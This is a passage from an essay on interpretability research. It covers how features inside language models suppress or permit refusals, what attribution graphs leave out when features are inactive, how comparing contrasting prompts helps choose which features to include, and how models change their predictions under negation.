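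Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Double prevention would lead one to expect this. Once the block was removed, the general support for naming a sport was enough to produce an answer, but nothing connected Batkin with a particular sport.

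In the reverse test, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "known answer" features while asking about Jordan. The model sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. However, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. To get interesting effects, they generally had to change features by much more than the features normally vary. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

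Such strong interventions show that the features can influence a refusal, but they are weaker evidence of how much the features normally influence one. A more specific test of double prevention would activate the "known answer" features for Batkin while holding the "can't answer" features at their normal level for him. If the model still apologised, the "known answer" features would have to act mainly through the "can't answer" features.

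A mistake the model made on its own is better evidence that the mechanism affects its behavior when no one intervenes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. Apparently Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers.

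The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in a small Google model and confirmed their effects by intervention. In the post's own tests, changing such features affected the model's answers even when its stored fact was wrong. In Arabic, for example, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. This fits the Karpathy case, because a feature can indicate familiarity without indicating that the answer is correct.

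### What a graph of active features leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues present their findings as attribution graphs, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces. They first replace the MLP layers with a simpler model built from 30 million learned features. Then, working back from the output for a given prompt, they draw the important active features as points and their effects on one another as arrows.

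An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so whatever its weights, it contributes nothing to the output, even if it would have had a strong effect when active. Suppose the "can't answer" features are completely inactive when the question is about Jordan. A graph traced back from "Basketball" would show what supports that word but would omit these features and the inhibition that suppressed them. We could not tell from the graph why the model answered about Jordan but not about Batkin.

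A graph can still show suppression by a feature that is active. Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that lower the logit of the word the model is about to produce, including one that suppresses "Austin" when it is the likely answer. These active features resemble the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small.

The graphs can also miss suppression that acts on attention, because Lindsey and colleagues copy the attention shares from the original model and treat them as fixed. A graph would not show how an S-inhibition head changes where a name mover attends, since that change is already built into the copied shares. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

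Adding every inactive feature would not help. Only a few of the 30 million are active on any one prompt, so almost all of them would appear in every graph. Features for bleach, rhymes and the state of Texas are presumably inactive when somebody asks about Jordan, and listing them does nothing to explain why the model outputs "Basketball".

It would also not be enough to include only the inactive features that would change the answer if they were active. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for harmful requests, which lead to refusals. Activating them strongly might well stop the model from naming Jordan's sport. Their inactivity would then be a cause of the answer by Woodward's test, which is the same problem as with the missing laser in the striatum.

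### Comparing two prompts

Barros's contrasts suggest a way to choose which inactive features to include in an attribution graph. A researcher could compare the prompt with a second one that gets a different response, and include an inactive feature only if it is active on the second prompt and activating it on the first would change the response. This application to attribution graphs is an inference from Barros's proposal, not an established method.

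The natural comparison for the question about Jordan is the one about Batkin. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin and inactive or weaker for Jordan, so their suppression belongs in the explanation. The harmful-request features should be inactive for both, so the explanation can leave them out. If we instead compared the question about Jordan with a request for bomb-making instructions, the inactivity of the harmful-request features would belong in the explanation.

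Lindsey and colleagues did something close to this. They identified the "can't answer" features from the Batkin prompt, checked that these were weaker for Jordan, and traced what was inhibiting them. If they had started from the answer "Basketball" alone, they might never have known which inactive features to trace.

We still need interventions after making a comparison, because the prompts about Jordan and Batkin differ in many features, some of which may not affect whether the model refuses. The comparison will also omit backups that are inactive on both prompts. This omission is correct if we want to know why the two responses differ. To explain why the model still works after somebody removes a head, we should instead compare the intact network with the damaged one, which will include the backups.

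### How models respond to "not"

The comparison is cleanest when the two prompts differ by a single word. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not" or another negation. A good answer to the negated question would be another city, such as Paris. Each of the eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated between 37% and 71% of its correct answers when the question was negated.

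Researchers examined successful cases of negation most closely in Gemma 3-12B, an open model from Google, and found that negation has three effects. Some attention heads attend less to words such as "Spain", which weakens the support for "Madrid". Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general. Certain MLP units promote a city the model tends to favour, such as Paris.

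The first of these changes is partly an absence of attention. One head gave words like "Spain" 36.3% of its attention in the original questions and only 8.6% in the negated ones. Someone who looked only at a negated question would see little attention on "Spain" and have no reason to mention it, but comparing it with the original question reveals the drop. When Yoon and colleagues restored the original contribution from these words, the model's preference for the original answer increased, so the drop also affects how strongly the model prefers that answer.

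A further experiment tested whether negation sends a common signal to the later layers. At the last word of the prompt, negation changes the activations in a similar direction whatever the question is about. Subtracting the average change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The signal is therefore a cause of the changed answers, but in more than half the cases removing it did not undo them.

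Yoon and colleagues think negation fails mainly when the suppression is too weak to overcome strong support for the original answer. Models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident, and the same head's attention fell only to 17.2% in failed cases. But the model still gave the original answer in 94.9% of failed cases when Yoon and colleagues completely removed the selected heads' contributions from words like "Spain". Doubling the change in the units that promote alternatives reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

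On these figures, weak promotion of an alternative seems to matter more than the reported weak suppression. Another possibility is self-repair, in which other heads supplied "Madrid" once the selected heads were ablated. The ablation would then underestimate what the selected heads normally do. Holding the later heads fixed would help distinguish these explanations.

The favourite answers provide a sharper test of the account. If a model avoids "Madrid" partly by promoting a favourite city, it should do badly when the favourite is itself the answer to avoid. Yoon and colleagues found this pattern before they retrained the model. Ordinary fine-tuning, which taught the model to rely on a few stock answers, made the contrast stronger. The proportion of changed answers rose from 53.2% to 94.8% when the favourite differed from the original answer, but fell from 34.2% to 18.8% when the two were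 the same. They then trained another copy to shift its preference further away from answers it was more confident about, without teaching it a particular replacement. With that copy, the proportion rose in both cases, to 67.1% when the favourite differed and 40.2% when it was the same.
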